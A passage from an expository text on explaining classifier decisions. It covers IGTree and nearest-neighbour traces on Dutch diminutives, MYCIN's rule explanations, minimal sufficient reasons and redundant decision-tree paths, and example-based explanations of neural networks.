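The training cases behind an IGTree output are those that reached the final node. For *faun*, these are *maan*, *baan*, *tuin* and *man*, while the neighbour search used only *fout*. With the full diminutive data, the two sets would probably overlap but still differ, because the 63 neighbours of *faun* seem to have been one-syllable nouns ending in *n*, while the tree's node for *n* holds nouns of any length.

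A developer who has kept the original cases can recover this support by running them through the tree and collecting those that end at or pass through the same node. The number of supporting cases varies greatly. An input whose coda never occurred in training gets the default at the root, which is based on all 2,999 nouns. A list of supporting cases is useless here, and the only accurate explanation is that *-tje* is the most common suffix in the data.

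Later versions of the software make part of this easier. The trees that TiMBL saves contain class counts at every node, but don't identify the cases. Debian's manual page for TiMBL also lists options to output the class distribution behind an answer and the matching depth, which is how far down the tree the input got. From the depth, a user can tell that *kan* passed two tests and *faun* only one.

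Both explanations can also be true of one program. The TiMBL manual describes a hybrid, TRIBL2, that follows the tree until the first mismatch and then switches to a nearest-neighbour search on the remaining features. For *faun*, it would follow the branch for *n* and then compare the word with the four nouns there, so both the path and the neighbours would be part of the trace.

### What a tree loses when it abstracts

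*Forgetting Exceptions* is mainly about accuracy, but its results are also relevant to explanation because they show which training cases a path excludes. The experiments covered four tasks: pronouncing English words with the right stress, tagging, attaching phrases as described above, and finding the boundaries of simple noun phrases. The training sets ranged from about 21,500 to more than 940,000 cases.

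In their first set of experiments, Daelemans and colleagues scored each case in a nearest-neighbour memory in two ways. Typicality is a case's average similarity to the other members of its class, divided by its average similarity to everything else. Words such as *czech* had low typicality because their spelling is unusual for English. Class prediction strength is the proportion of times that a case has the right class when it is another case's nearest neighbour. They then removed between 1 and 50 percent of the cases from the memory, starting from either end of each scale, and tested the program again.

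No method of removing training cases reliably improved accuracy. In the pronunciation task, removing just 1 percent by any criterion made the program significantly less accurate. In tagging, removing the least typical 1 percent also significantly reduced accuracy, but removing the most typical 10 percent did not. In the noun-phrase task, the researchers could remove up to 30 percent of the cases without a significant drop, at least when they removed the weakest predictors. When atypical cases served as nearest neighbours, they supported correct decisions more often than wrong ones, so an odd-looking neighbour is not in itself a reason for a user to dismiss a decision.

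In the second set, the researchers compared the full memory with IGTree and with C5.0, a commercial program that builds and prunes trees in a more conventional way. These are the percentages of correct outputs:

| Task | Nearest neighbours | IGTree | C5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 93.45 | 93.09 | 92.48 |
| Tagging | 97.94 | 97.75 | 97.97 |
| Phrase attachment | 83.48 | 78.28 | 80.89 |
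| Noun phrases | 98.07 | 97.28 | not completed |

The nearest-neighbour search beat IGTree on all four tasks. It beat C5.0 on two of three, and C5.0 ran out of memory on the fourth. Most of the gaps are small, but IGTree scored five percentage points lower on phrase attachment, where the data are sparse and many test words never occurred in training.

Part of the loss comes from pruning. When the researchers turned it off in C5.0 and let the program make a branch for a single case, accuracy on pronunciation rose from 92.48 to 93.34 percent. This made little difference on the other two tasks. They consider a second cause more serious because no setting can remove it. Once an input follows a branch, every training case on the other branches becomes unavailable, including those more similar to the input overall.

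To check this, they calculated how far each test case was from the training cases that each program used to decide it. Among the test cases that IGTree got wrong and the neighbour search got right, IGTree had used more distant training cases in 69 percent for pronunciation, 90 percent for tagging, 55 percent for phrase attachment and all of them for noun phrases. In these instances a closer training case existed, but the tree could not reach it. Accuracy also generally fell as the distance to the supporting cases grew.

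The closer case isn't always right, as *fout* and *faun* show, and IGTree alone was right on 111 of the phrases. But a developer could still make a useful check by looking up the nearest stored case for each output and flagging the output if that case lies outside the final node and has a different class. The path would still be the trace, and the flag would warn the user that the path had missed a closer case.

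Abstraction also helps with explanation, because a heavily simplified tree is small enough to read. With at least 50 cases required on every branch, C5.0 needed only 34 nodes for phrase attachment and lost little accuracy compared with its larger trees. However, the tree was small partly because C5.0 grouped many values on one branch. A single test could therefore stand for a long list of words, and a path with only three such tests could still be long to read.

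### Trees that choose a new test at every branch

IGTree is unusual in testing the features in one fixed order. The standard methods C4.5 (the predecessor of C5.0) and CART choose the next test at each node, using only the cases that reach it. After testing the coda, one branch may test the vowel while another tests the stress.

C4.5 chooses the second test on a path because it separates the cases that passed the first, whereas IGTree chooses it because the feature ranked second on average over the whole training set. That test may not help separate the cases at hand, so an IGTree path can contain tests that the answer did not need. Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel (1997), in *A Feature-Relevance Heuristic for Indexing and Compressing Large Case Bases*, acknowledge that the fixed order ignores interactions between features. They list five standard datasets on which IGTree did significantly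 worse than nearest neighbours. One was tic-tac-toe, in which a square matters only in combination with others.

Both kinds of tree also have the weakness, as explanations, that a small change in the training data can produce a different tree. Suppose someone adds *been* (leg, *beentje*) to the seven nouns. The gain ratio of the vowel falls from 0.63 to 0.54, mainly because there is now one more vowel, which raises the split info. The gain ratio of the onset falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, so IGTree now tests the onset second, before the vowel. For *kan*, the program follows the branch for *n*, finds no noun there that begins with *k*, and outputs the default. The answer changes from the correct *-etje* to the incorrect *-tje*.

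*Been* is irrelevant to *kan*, and the new tree classifies all eight training nouns correctly, as a tree with the old order of tests would. The nearest neighbour of *kan* is *man* both before and after the change. A program that recalculated the gain ratios at the node for *n* would also have avoided the problem here, since the vowel scores 0.38 among those five nouns and the onset only 0.21.

However, recalculating also introduces instability. The program has fewer cases to work with at each successive level, so near-ties between features become more likely, and a single case can determine which feature it tests next. A different choice changes everything below that node, but the effect stays within one branch unless the root changes. In IGTree, by contrast, a swap in the ranking can affect every path long enough to reach the swapped tests.

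The TiMBL manual warns that when features are about equally informative, a slightly different weighting can give "a completely different tree". One such task in the 1997 IGTree experiments was hyphenating English words from a letter and its three neighbours on each side. The three most informative letters had information gains of 0.093, 0.083 and 0.081 bits, so differences of about a hundredth of a bit or less determined the order of the tests. IGTree got 94.5 percent right, and an unweighted nearest-neighbour search 95.3 percent. In a Dutch pronunciation task, the letter to be pronounced had a gain of 3.06 bits and the next best only 0.86, so a slightly different weighting would not have changed the first test.

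Even on the Dutch task, two trees could be about equally accurate while using different tests. IGTree got 97.07 percent of the sounds right and unpruned C4.5 got 97.03 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both programs used information gain, so both started with the same letter, but after that C4.5 could choose different tests on different branches. For a given word, the two could output the same sound and report different paths, just as two sets of feature weights can support the same suffix with different nouns. A path shows how one particular tree reached its answer, which is not enough evidence to conclude that the task itself depends on those tests.

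### MYCIN and the reasons behind the rules

Explaining an output by the tests that led to it is an older idea than memory-based learning. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections and their treatment. It used several hundred if-then rules that the researchers had written with medical experts. A physician could ask why it was requesting a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules involved. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued that experts and non-experts alike would more readily accept a program that could explain its actions.

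William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and, as he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), wrote an essay that year on why its rule about tetracycline was so hard to understand. The rule simply bars giving this antibiotic to children under a certain age. It omits the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing teeth and bones and can stain the teeth permanently. A physician who knows only the rule has no basis for making an exception when an untreated infection would be worse than stained teeth.

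Clancey turned this into a general argument in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (1981; journal article 1983). MYCIN could display its rules, but they contained neither the knowledge that justified them nor the strategy behind them. One rule checked that the patient was an adult before checking for alcoholism. This order kept the system from asking physicians whether a small child was an alcoholic, but nothing in the rule indicated that purpose.

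Wallis and Shortliffe note that the medical rules were largely designed for efficiency, so they often left out causes that an expert would know and a novice might need. Their example is a rule for combining two antibiotics, carbenicillin and an aminoglycoside. The rule leaves out the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other against a dangerous infection.

Learned tests have the same gap, and it is harder to fill. In the tree of seven nouns, the branch for *m* leads to *-pje*. A linguist would explain that speakers make both *m* and *p* with the lips, so the suffix has adapted to the consonant before it, and that the same thing happens at the back of the mouth when *woning* becomes *woninkje*. The tree contains the branch but not the explanation. With MYCIN, one could ask the expert who wrote the rule, but the only reason for a learned test is that the coda had the highest gain ratio in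 the training data. That explains how the test was chosen, but the same criterion would have chosen the serial number in the earlier example ahead of ten real features.

Clancey writes that in the 1970s his group saw such added reasons as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he took a more modest view, calling them "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret a rule and improve it later but do not prove it right. The linguist's account of *-pje* is even further removed from the rule it explains, since it played no part in designing the tree. It gives a reader good reason to trust the branch for *m* after a long vowel, and to doubt that branch when it turns *kam* into *kampje*.

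## Finding which features were enough for the decision

A path can contain tests that the answer did not need, and a list of neighbours does not show which of the shared features mattered. A sufficient reason, a set of features whose values fix the class on their own, addresses both problems. Formally, for a classifier f and an input x with class c, a feature set X is a sufficient reason if:

f(y) = c for every input y that has the same values as x on the features in X

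All the features together are always sufficient for the decision, but a user learns nothing from that, so researchers look for smaller sets. A sufficient reason is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any one feature is removed. It is minimum if no other sufficient reason has fewer features.

Barceló and colleagues illustrate the difference with three features that each take the value 0 or 1. The memory holds all eight possible cases. Three cases, (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), have class 1, and the other five have class 0. The class is therefore 1 if the third feature and at least one of the other two are 1. For the input (0, 0, 0), the third feature is a sufficient reason because every case with a 0 there has class 0. The first two features together are also a sufficient reason, though neither is enough alone. Both sets are therefore minimal, but only the third feature is minimum.

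A counterfactual for this input has to change two values, because changing any single value leaves the class at 0. The nearest counterfactuals are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) uses a close link between counterfactuals and sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from every set of features whose values can be changed to alter the class. Otherwise, someone could alter the class without changing any feature in the reason. Here, those sets are features 1 and 3, and features 2 and 3. Feature 3 alone covers both sets, as do features 1 and 2 together, and these are the only two minimal reasons.

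### A path with m tests where one is enough

Decision trees have long had a reputation for clarity. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001, "On interpretability, trees rate an A+". Izza and colleagues argue that this reputation depends on short paths, and prove that some paths cannot be short.

Their proof uses the OR function, which has m features with values 0 or 1:

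f(x₁, …, xₘ) = x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ … ∨ xₘ

The class is 1 if at least one feature is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tree classifies every input correctly and never tests a feature twice on one path. Whichever feature it tests first, the class is 1 if that feature is 1, but if it is 0, the same problem remains with m − 1 features and the tree has to test another. The path on which every tested feature is 0 therefore tests all m features.

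If an input's only 1 is in the feature that the tree tests last, its path has m tests. The first m − 1 find a 0, but the single 1 is a sufficient reason for the decision. Reordering the tests does not avoid this, because some feature always comes last.

This is a worst case, and most inputs go through fewer unnecessary tests. With ten features, nine of the tree's 11 paths contain unnecessary tests, and these nine cover 511 of the 1,024 possible inputs. But half of all inputs are classified after one test, so the average input goes through only about one unnecessary test. Experiments are needed to measure how common redundancy is, because the proof shows only that it is sometimes unavoidable.

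### Dropping one feature at a time

Izza and colleagues also give a simple procedure for removing the unnecessary features from a path:

1. Fix every feature on the path at the values the path requires, and leave all other features free.
2. Free one of the fixed features.
3. Search the tree from the root. Where a node tests a fixed feature, follow only the matching branch. Where it tests a free feature, follow every branch.
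4. If the search reaches a different class, fix the feature again. Otherwise, leave it free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining feature on the path. The features that are still fixed at the end are a minimal sufficient reason.

The Dutch diminutives provide an example. When *been* joined the seven training nouns, IGTree began to test the onset before the vowel. In that tree, *maan* passes three tests (coda *n*, onset *m*, vowel *aa*) and gets *-tje*. The procedure then runs as follows, treating each default class as one more leaf:

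| Feature freed | Other classes the search reaches | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Coda | *-pje* and *-je* | keep |
| Onset | none | drop |
| Vowel (with the onset already free) | *-etje* | keep |

The coda and the vowel are enough.

One pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient reason never makes it insufficient. A feature that was needed while many others were fixed is therefore still needed when fewer are. Each search visits a node at most once, so the total time grows with the size of the tree times the number of features. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) describes the check in step 4 slightly differently, as cutting the tree down to the branches that fit the fixed values and seeing whether all the remaining leaves have the same class.

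However, the result can depend on the order in which the procedure frees the features. In the three-feature example, freeing them in the order 1, 2, 3 leaves only feature 3, while starting with feature 3 leaves features 1 and 2. Finding the smallest reason is NP-hard, as Izza and colleagues note, so no known method is fast in every case.

A single minimal reason can also mislead users. The proofs in *ExplAIner* (2026) include trees in which one input has exactly two minimal reasons with no feature in common. A user who saw only one might wrongly conclude that the features in the other were irrelevant.

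Izza and colleagues apply their method to a published tree for tic-tac-toe, which predicts from a finished board whether player x has won. The tree comes from OSDT, a program that searches for the best balance between accuracy and a small number of leaves. One path predicts a win when x holds the top right and bottom right squares but not the middle, top left or bottom left. The researchers kept the two right-hand squares fixed, tried all eight combinations of the other three, and got a prediction of a win each time. The two right-hand squares are therefore sufficient for the prediction, and the other three features, 60 percent of the path, are redundant.

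Two corners do not make a line. They are sufficient for the output of the tree, which is only 83 percent accurate, but they are a poor reason to believe that x has won. This is easier to notice with two squares than with the five on the full path, which might lead a reader to suppose that the tree had ruled out the other lines.

### How common redundant paths are

The tic-tac-toe tree is one of four published trees built by OSDT and its successor GOSDT that Izza and colleagues examined. In each tree, between 55 and 75 percent of the paths contained at least one unnecessary feature. The trees are small, with five to nine paths each, and 18 of the 29 paths in total had an unnecessary feature. In a tree built by BinOCT, another optimising program, the share was only 28 percent.

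Another of the four trees predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. For a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, it predicts reoffending. The conditions on the path are an age of at most 25, two or three prior offences, and no juvenile crimes. The procedure drops the last condition because the clean juvenile record did not count against the defendant. A defendant shown the full path could reasonably ask why it did.

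The procedure chooses which features to keep but does not widen their ranges. It therefore keeps the number of prior offences as "two or three", even though the tree also predicts reoffending for more than three. Izza and colleagues left widening the ranges to future work, and *ReasonX* (2026) mentions their later proposal, called inflated explanations.

All 24 example trees that the researchers list from textbooks and papers have at least one redundant path. This is not very surprising, because any tree with two classes and three leaves that tests two different features has one. Two of its leaves must share a class, and for the deeper of these leaves, the result of the second test alone is enough to determine the class.

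The largest experiment covered trees that the researchers trained themselves on 67 public data sets, with 2 to 58 features and 87 to 58,000 cases. They used two programs. Interpretable AI is a commercial tool that aims for readable trees, and they limited it to a depth of six. ITI (Incremental Tree Induction) is an older program, which they ran with pruning switched on. They then checked every path for redundancy:

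| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant paths, average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible inputs on redundant paths, average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Possible inputs on redundant paths, highest | 89% | 98% |

The results vary widely between data sets. With Interpretable AI, 86 percent of the paths were redundant on a data set about cars, and none were on one about handwritten digits. The coverage figures count possible inputs rather than actual ones, so they do not measure how often users would receive a redundant explanation. A path might cover a large share of the possible combinations of values but hardly any real cases.

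In deep trees, a path can have far more tests than a minimal reason has features. One ITI path for thyroid data had 40 tests, while its minimal reasons had five or six features. Part of this gap probably comes from ITI testing the same feature several times along a path. If so, five features can represent more than five conditions.

Removing the redundant tests took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree with Interpretable AI, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree. A developer who already reports paths could easily mark the unnecessary tests, and so show both the full path and the shorter reason.

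### Sufficient reasons for nearest-neighbour classifiers

A memory of stored cases has no branches to search, but Barceló and colleagues show that a program can still easily check whether a set of features is sufficient when the class comes from a single nearest neighbour. For each stored case of a different class, the program builds a mixed input that keeps the original values of the features in the set and takes all other values from the stored case. The set is sufficient if every mixed input still gets the original class.

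It is enough to check the inputs made by copying a stored case's values onto the free features. If any input with the same fixed values received a different class, its nearest neighbour would be a stored case of that class. Copying that case's values onto the free features would bring the input closer to that case by at least as much as to any other stored case. That case would therefore remain the nearest, and the changed input would also receive the different class. Barceló and colleagues prove this for the Hamming distance, which is the number of features on which two cases with values 0 and 1 differ. The same argument works for TiMBL's weighted overlap distance if there are no ties.

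With the original seven nouns in memory and the same gain-ratio weights as before, the nearest neighbour of *kan* is *man*, so *kan* gets *-etje*. To check whether the vowel and coda are sufficient, the program combines *-an* with the onsets of the six nouns that take other suffixes. This gives *man*, *ban*, *tan*, *ran*, *han* and *fan*. All six are nearest to *man*, so the two features are sufficient, although *ban* is only slightly closer to *man* (distance 0.62) than to *baan* (0.63).

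Neither the vowel nor the coda of *kan* is enough on its own to determine its suffix. Keeping only the vowel and taking the other features from *fout* gives *fat*, which is nearest to *fout* and gets *-je*. Keeping only the coda and taking the other features from *maan* gives *maan* itself, which has a different suffix from *kan*. The minimal reason therefore contains both features, as does the path of *kan* in the tree built from the same nouns.

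With three neighbours, this shortcut no longer works because the output depends on a majority. Moving an input towards one case of the other class can move it away from the second case that the majority needs. Barceló and colleagues work out how hard each problem becomes for two classes and an odd number of neighbours k. They consider Euclidean (straight-line) distance, city-block distance (the sum of the differences on each feature) and Hamming distance.

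| Distance | k | Checking whether a feature set is sufficient | Finding a smallest reason | Finding a counterfactual within a given distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | any fixed k | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| City-block | 1 | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| City-block | 3 or more | coNP-complete | NP-hard | NP-complete |
| Hamming | 1 | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
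| Hamming | 3 or more | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

"Polynomial" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data. No method can guarantee this for any of the other entries unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. Wherever the check is polynomial, a program can find a minimal reason by dropping features one at a time, as with a tree.

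The proof that smallest reasons are hard to find relies on a well-known network problem, which is to choose as few points as possible so that every connection has at least one chosen end. In the simplest version, with Hamming distance and k = 1, each point becomes a feature. Each connection becomes a stored negative case with 1s at the features for its two ends and 0s elsewhere. For each negative case, the memory also holds two positive cases, each made by changing a different one of the two 1s to a 0. The input to explain is all zeros and is positive.

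If a feature set misses both ends of some connection, setting those two features to 1 reaches a negative case, so the set is not sufficient. If it includes at least one end of every connection, some positive case is closer than each negative one, so the set is sufficient. A program that could quickly find the smallest sufficient set would therefore also solve the network problem.

Counterfactuals are easier to find with the Euclidean distance because the points equally far from two stored cases form a flat surface. The region belonging to each class therefore consists of pieces with flat sides, and standard optimisation methods can find the nearest point in each piece, but the number of pieces rises steeply with k. With the city-block distance, the boundary is not flat, and for k = 1 the problem is hard even with one stored case in each class.

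These results are for the worst case, and practical problems may be easier. Barceló and colleagues trained a classifier with k = 1 on black-and-white images of handwritten 4s and 9s, each with 784 pixels. It correctly classified one test image as a 4. The nearest counterfactual, which it classified as a 9, differed from that image in 13 pixels. They note that these pixels correspond to key differences between the shapes of the two digits, which a user would struggle to find by comparing the test image with its nearest neighbour.

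The number of changes also indicates how close the decision was. Each changed pixel can bring the image at most one pixel closer to a stored 9 and take it at most one pixel further from a stored 4, so the nearest 9 was originally at most 26 pixels further away than the nearest 4. The altered image doesn't have to look like a 9 to a person, because it only has to be closer to a stored 9 than to any stored 4.

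With k = 1 and hundreds of features, the researchers could compute explanations on a laptop in under two minutes, even for the problems that are hard in theory. They report "thousands" of stored cases in their introduction, but up to a thousand when they discuss the experiments. Both figures are well below the 60,000 training images in the full digit collection. A general-purpose optimisation program scaled better than a logic solver, though it ran on eight processor threads while the solver used one.

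### A shorter reason is no longer a trace

Izza and colleagues equate interpretability with short explanations, and by that standard their results count against paths as explanations. But a redundant path is still an exact trace of the steps the program carried out. The tic-tac-toe program tested the middle square, and the result determined which square it tested next. The shorter explanation, "bottom right and top right", does not correspond to any sequence of steps it carried out.

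A sufficient reason can even consist of features that the program never tested. Suppose x holds all four corners but not the middle. The same tree tests the middle, the top left and the bottom left, and then predicts a win. The two right-hand corners are again a sufficient reason, although the program tested neither. Izza and colleagues find such reasons unhelpful and restrict their explanations to features on the path.

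A sufficient reason depends only on which output the program gives for each input, not on how it computes that output. This is sometimes an advantage, because two trees that give the same output for every input can have different paths but always have the same sufficient reasons. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) describes a method that rewrites a tree as a logical formula with the same outputs and takes explanations without redundant features from the formula. A developer could then replace a tree with an equivalent one without changing the possible explanations. Trees that are only about equally accurate can still have different explanations, since they can disagree on individual inputs.

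*ReasonX* defends the path for a different reason, which is that a user may know only some of the input's values, such as an applicant's age but not their income. The tree's output may then depend on the missing values, in which case a sufficient reason has no single class to guarantee. The paper also says that sufficient reasons are generally intractable to compute, but the procedure above quickly finds a minimal one for a fully specified input and an ordinary decision tree.

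Shortening an explanation can also hide how strong the evidence was. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that a sufficient reason guarantees the class but not the model's confidence in it. Some inputs it covers may get that class by a large margin and others, like *ban*, by a very small one. The paper proposes extending the guarantee to confidence.

### Inputs that never occur

The definition of a sufficient reason covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. For a one-syllable noun in the diminutive data, the check would also include inputs whose second syllable has a coda but no vowel. If only such impossible inputs received a different suffix, the procedure would keep a feature that isn't needed for any real noun.

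One remedy is to exclude impossible inputs with explicit rules. Izza and colleagues describe a logical version of their method that accepts such rules as constraints on the features, and it still runs in polynomial time if they are simple if-then rules. Excluding inputs leaves fewer possible counterexamples, so the reasons can only stay the same or become shorter. But the developer has to know the rules, and a wrong one would invalidate the guarantee.

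Such constraints can make a test redundant, as in MYCIN's rule about age and alcoholism. If we add the constraint that every alcoholic patient is an adult, the rule no longer needs its age test. An explanation without that test would be shorter and still logically sufficient, but it would omit the step that kept MYCIN from asking physicians whether a child was an alcoholic.

Another option is to consider only inputs close to the original. *FAME* (2026) does this for neural networks by guaranteeing the class only within a small box around the input. This excludes most of the strange combinations, but a user can no longer apply the reason to a case outside the box. The explanation can still be long. If a slight change to any single feature can change the class, the only sufficient reason is the whole input.

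Researchers have also relaxed the guarantee so that the class only has to stay the same with high probability. This can go wrong with the OR function. Suppose it has ten features, all inputs are equally likely, and a reason only has to preserve the class for 99 percent of them. Since 1,023 of the 1,024 inputs have class 1, the empty set qualifies as a reason for class 1. The explanation is then only that almost every input has class 1, much like a default class at the root of a tree.

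Dropping one feature at a time also becomes unreliable with probabilities, because adding features to a reason can weaken it. For example, fixing nine of the ten features at 0 lowers the share of inputs with class 1 to a half. Starting from the input whose only 1 is in the last feature, the procedure might try to drop that feature while the nine zeros are still fixed. It would keep the feature because the share without it is only 50 percent. It would then drop all nine zeros and stop, without rechecking the last feature, which would by then be unnecessary too.

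According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), other procedures have this difficulty too. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find probabilistic reasons for a tree's individual decisions, even if the features are independent. There is a polynomial-time method for finding probabilistic reasons that apply across all inputs. A developer would also need a realistic estimate of how likely each input is, because the probabilities in the explanation would be only as accurate as that estimate.

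All of this assumes that an input is a fixed list of features, in which case the whole list is always a sufficient reason. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) examines graphs and strings, where an explanation is a part of the graph or string. Whether a sufficient explanation exists then depends on the classifier and on which kinds of parts one may select. Suppose a program labels a text "polite" if it contains no swear words. No fragment of a polite text guarantees that label, because a longer text could contain both the same fragment and a swear word.

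## Finding a neural network's nearest training examples

A neural network classifies an input by passing it through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces is the network's internal representation of the input at that layer. The last layer usually computes a score for each class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. Training uses examples to adjust the numbers inside the layers, but the finished network doesn't use those examples when it classifies an input.

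A developer can still show training examples next to the network's output. What these examples explain depends on how the program finds them and on whether they have any part in the decision:

| Design | How the program finds the examples | What decides the output |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-feature neighbours | Distance between the inputs themselves | The network |
| Model-based neighbours | Distance based on the network's internal representations, or on feature weights taken from it | The network |
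| Neighbour classifier | Distance between internal representations | The examples |

### Examples that contradict the output

A program that compares raw features doesn't use the network, so it can present two inputs as similar when the model treats them very differently. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) gives the example of a fraud detector that first checks a payment's amount against a $10,000 limit. Two payments that differ only in amount can fall on opposite sides of the limit, and the detector then applies different tests to them.

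The neighbours can contradict the output. In *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, Dodge (2022) discusses explanations that tell the user how many people in the training data had exactly the same features as a defendant, and how many of them reoffended. An earlier study by Dodge and co-authors found that for 16 percent of the test cases, fewer than half of the people with identical features shared the label, and Dodge calls the explanations in such cases self-refuting.

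The model may still be right in these cases. If only three people match a defendant exactly and one of them reoffended, a model that has also learned from thousands of similar people may have good grounds to predict reoffending. But the matching people don't explain its prediction. As with neighbours retrieved for IGTree, a user won't notice this when the matching people's outcomes happen to agree with the prediction.

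Dodge concludes that developers shouldn't explain a model with examples unless it is a nearest-neighbour classifier or similar. This rule would exclude most models in use. In a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, nearest-neighbour methods had no category of their own, and only 3.3 percent of answers fell under "other".

Dodge also objects that distances are hard to interpret. A difference of a given size may change the class in one region of the data and have no effect in another. Distances are even less reliable when the data leave out important features. For example, an insurer's records may not include how much a driver drinks, so two drivers whose records look alike may pose very different risks. Even a good example is only evidence, since one similar case doesn't prove anything about the next.

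Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, agrees that examples are suitable only where similar problems tend to have similar solutions. Car accidents depend heavily on chance, so one driver's accident is weak evidence about another driver, while the prices of comparable houses are much better evidence about the price of a house. But he distinguishes trust in an answer from trust in a system. Any relevant and reliable past case can help a user judge an answer. To judge the system, the user needs cases that the program retrieved using the same factors that the model used to decide.

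Dodge and Leake therefore agree more than their titles suggest, because neither thinks that raw-feature neighbours explain how a model reached its output. They disagree about whether retrieving examples based on the model's own factors would solve the problem, which depends on how well a distance measure can capture those factors.

### Taking feature weights from the network

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, use the term "twin system" for a neural network paired with a nearest-neighbour program that runs on the same training cases. The network makes the prediction, and the neighbour program uses feature weights extracted from the network to find similar cases for the user. If the network predicts the price of a house, for example, the user sees the details and prices of houses that are similar in the features that most affect the network's output.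 Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers on true twin systems, the earliest from 1999.

A South Korean group developed one of the first ways to extract the weights, called sensitivity. For a network f and n training cases, the weight of feature i is:

wᵢ = (1/n) Σ |f(x) − f(x with feature i set to 0)|

The sum runs over the training cases x. Unlike TiMBL's gain ratios, which depend only on the training data, these weights depend on the network. A feature that the network ignores gets a weight of zero, however informative it is. One weakness is that setting a feature to zero can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a house with no rooms.

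Like TiMBL's weights, sensitivity is an average over all cases, so it can hide a feature that matters only for some of them. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, instead calculate new weights for every input:

1. Make artificial cases by changing one feature of the input at a time.
2. Run the network on each artificial case.
3. Fit a linear model to the results, giving more importance to the cases closest to the input.
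4. Use the size of each feature's coefficient as its weight, and find the nearest real training case.

Their example is a network that predicts the alcohol level in a person's blood. The level rises for a while after the last drink and then falls. The linear model is close to a tangent to this curve, so its slope is positive soon after drinking, close to zero at the peak, and negative later. At the peak, the time since the last drink therefore gets almost no weight. The program could then show someone who stopped drinking hours earlier as a near neighbour, even though the network would predict a much lower level for that person. Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues point out in *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning* that there is no theoretical reason why such coefficients should work as weights in a distance.

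In practice, too, calculating weights for each input has not always worked better than using one set for all inputs. Keane and Kenny report a comparison of twin systems in which LIME, a later method that also fits a linear model around the input, was not appreciably better than popular methods that use one set of weights.

The fraud-alert paper took a more direct approach, treating two payments as similar if their SHAP scores were similar. SHAP scores how much each feature contributed to a particular output. The paper then simulated an analyst who judges an alert by the known classes of its neighbours, giving more weight to closer ones. On three of four data sets, including real fraud data from a Dutch bank, this analyst mostly ranked the alerts better than the model's confidence did. Distances based on SHAP scores often worked best. But on two of the data sets, the analyst typically needed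 about 20 neighbours to beat the model, so a single similar case might not be enough. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, but the same method can be used with a neural network.

### Distances between internal representations

Caruana and colleagues proposed another solution in 1999, which was to use the trained model itself as the distance metric. As Keane and Kenny describe it, they had a network that predicted whether patients would die of pneumonia. To explain a prediction, they compared the patient's internal representation with those of all the training patients:

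d(x, y) = √ Σ (hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(y))²

Here hⱼ(x) is the j-th number in the hidden layer for patient x. Patients count as similar if the network computes similar numbers for them, even if their raw features differ. In a decision tree, cases count as similar if they fall in the same leaf. Keane and Kenny note that the 1999 paper reported neither detailed results nor tests with users.

This distance takes account of the network's computation up to the hidden layer but not what happens afterwards. Suppose the hidden layer has only two numbers, and the network multiplies the first by 5, ignores the second, and outputs "high risk" if the result is above 2:

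| Patient | Hidden layer | Distance from the new patient | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.6, 0.1 | | 3.0 | high risk |
| A | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | low risk |
| B | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.0 | high risk |

The program would show patient A, although the network treats B exactly like the new patient. Multiplying each number by its weight in the last layer before measuring the distance would correct this, putting B at distance 0 and A at 1.5. Some twin systems do something similar, using methods that estimate how much each part of the network contributed to the output.

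Such neighbours can help diagnose errors even if the metric is imperfect. Keane and Kenny give the example of a network that classified a handwritten 6 as a 0. Its nearest training cases were labelled 0 but looked like 6s. This suggests a problem with the training data, which a developer could check. It doesn't prove that these particular images caused the error, since the network doesn't retrieve training images when it classifies a new one. Testing that would require estimating their influence, meaning how the output would change if the network were trained without them.

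Olsson and colleagues use neighbours to check the model's reliability. Their program finds the past cases for which the model's class probabilities are most similar to those for the new case, and reports the share that the model classified correctly, which they call the local accuracy. They tested this on more than 1,900 faulty steel plates with seven types of fault, using a simple probabilistic model that was right only a little over 70 percent of the time. For some plates, the model gave its chosen class a high probability although its local accuracy was very low, which gives a user good reason to doubt the output. The local accuracy can justify an output or warn against trusting it, but a user can learn little from it about how the model reached its answer, because two plates can have the same probabilities for different reasons.

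### Classifiers that use the neighbours to decide

Dodge's main objection no longer applies if the examples decide the output. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) search for the nearest training cases at every layer of a network and choose the class from the labels of all these neighbours. They also measure how well the training data support the decision.

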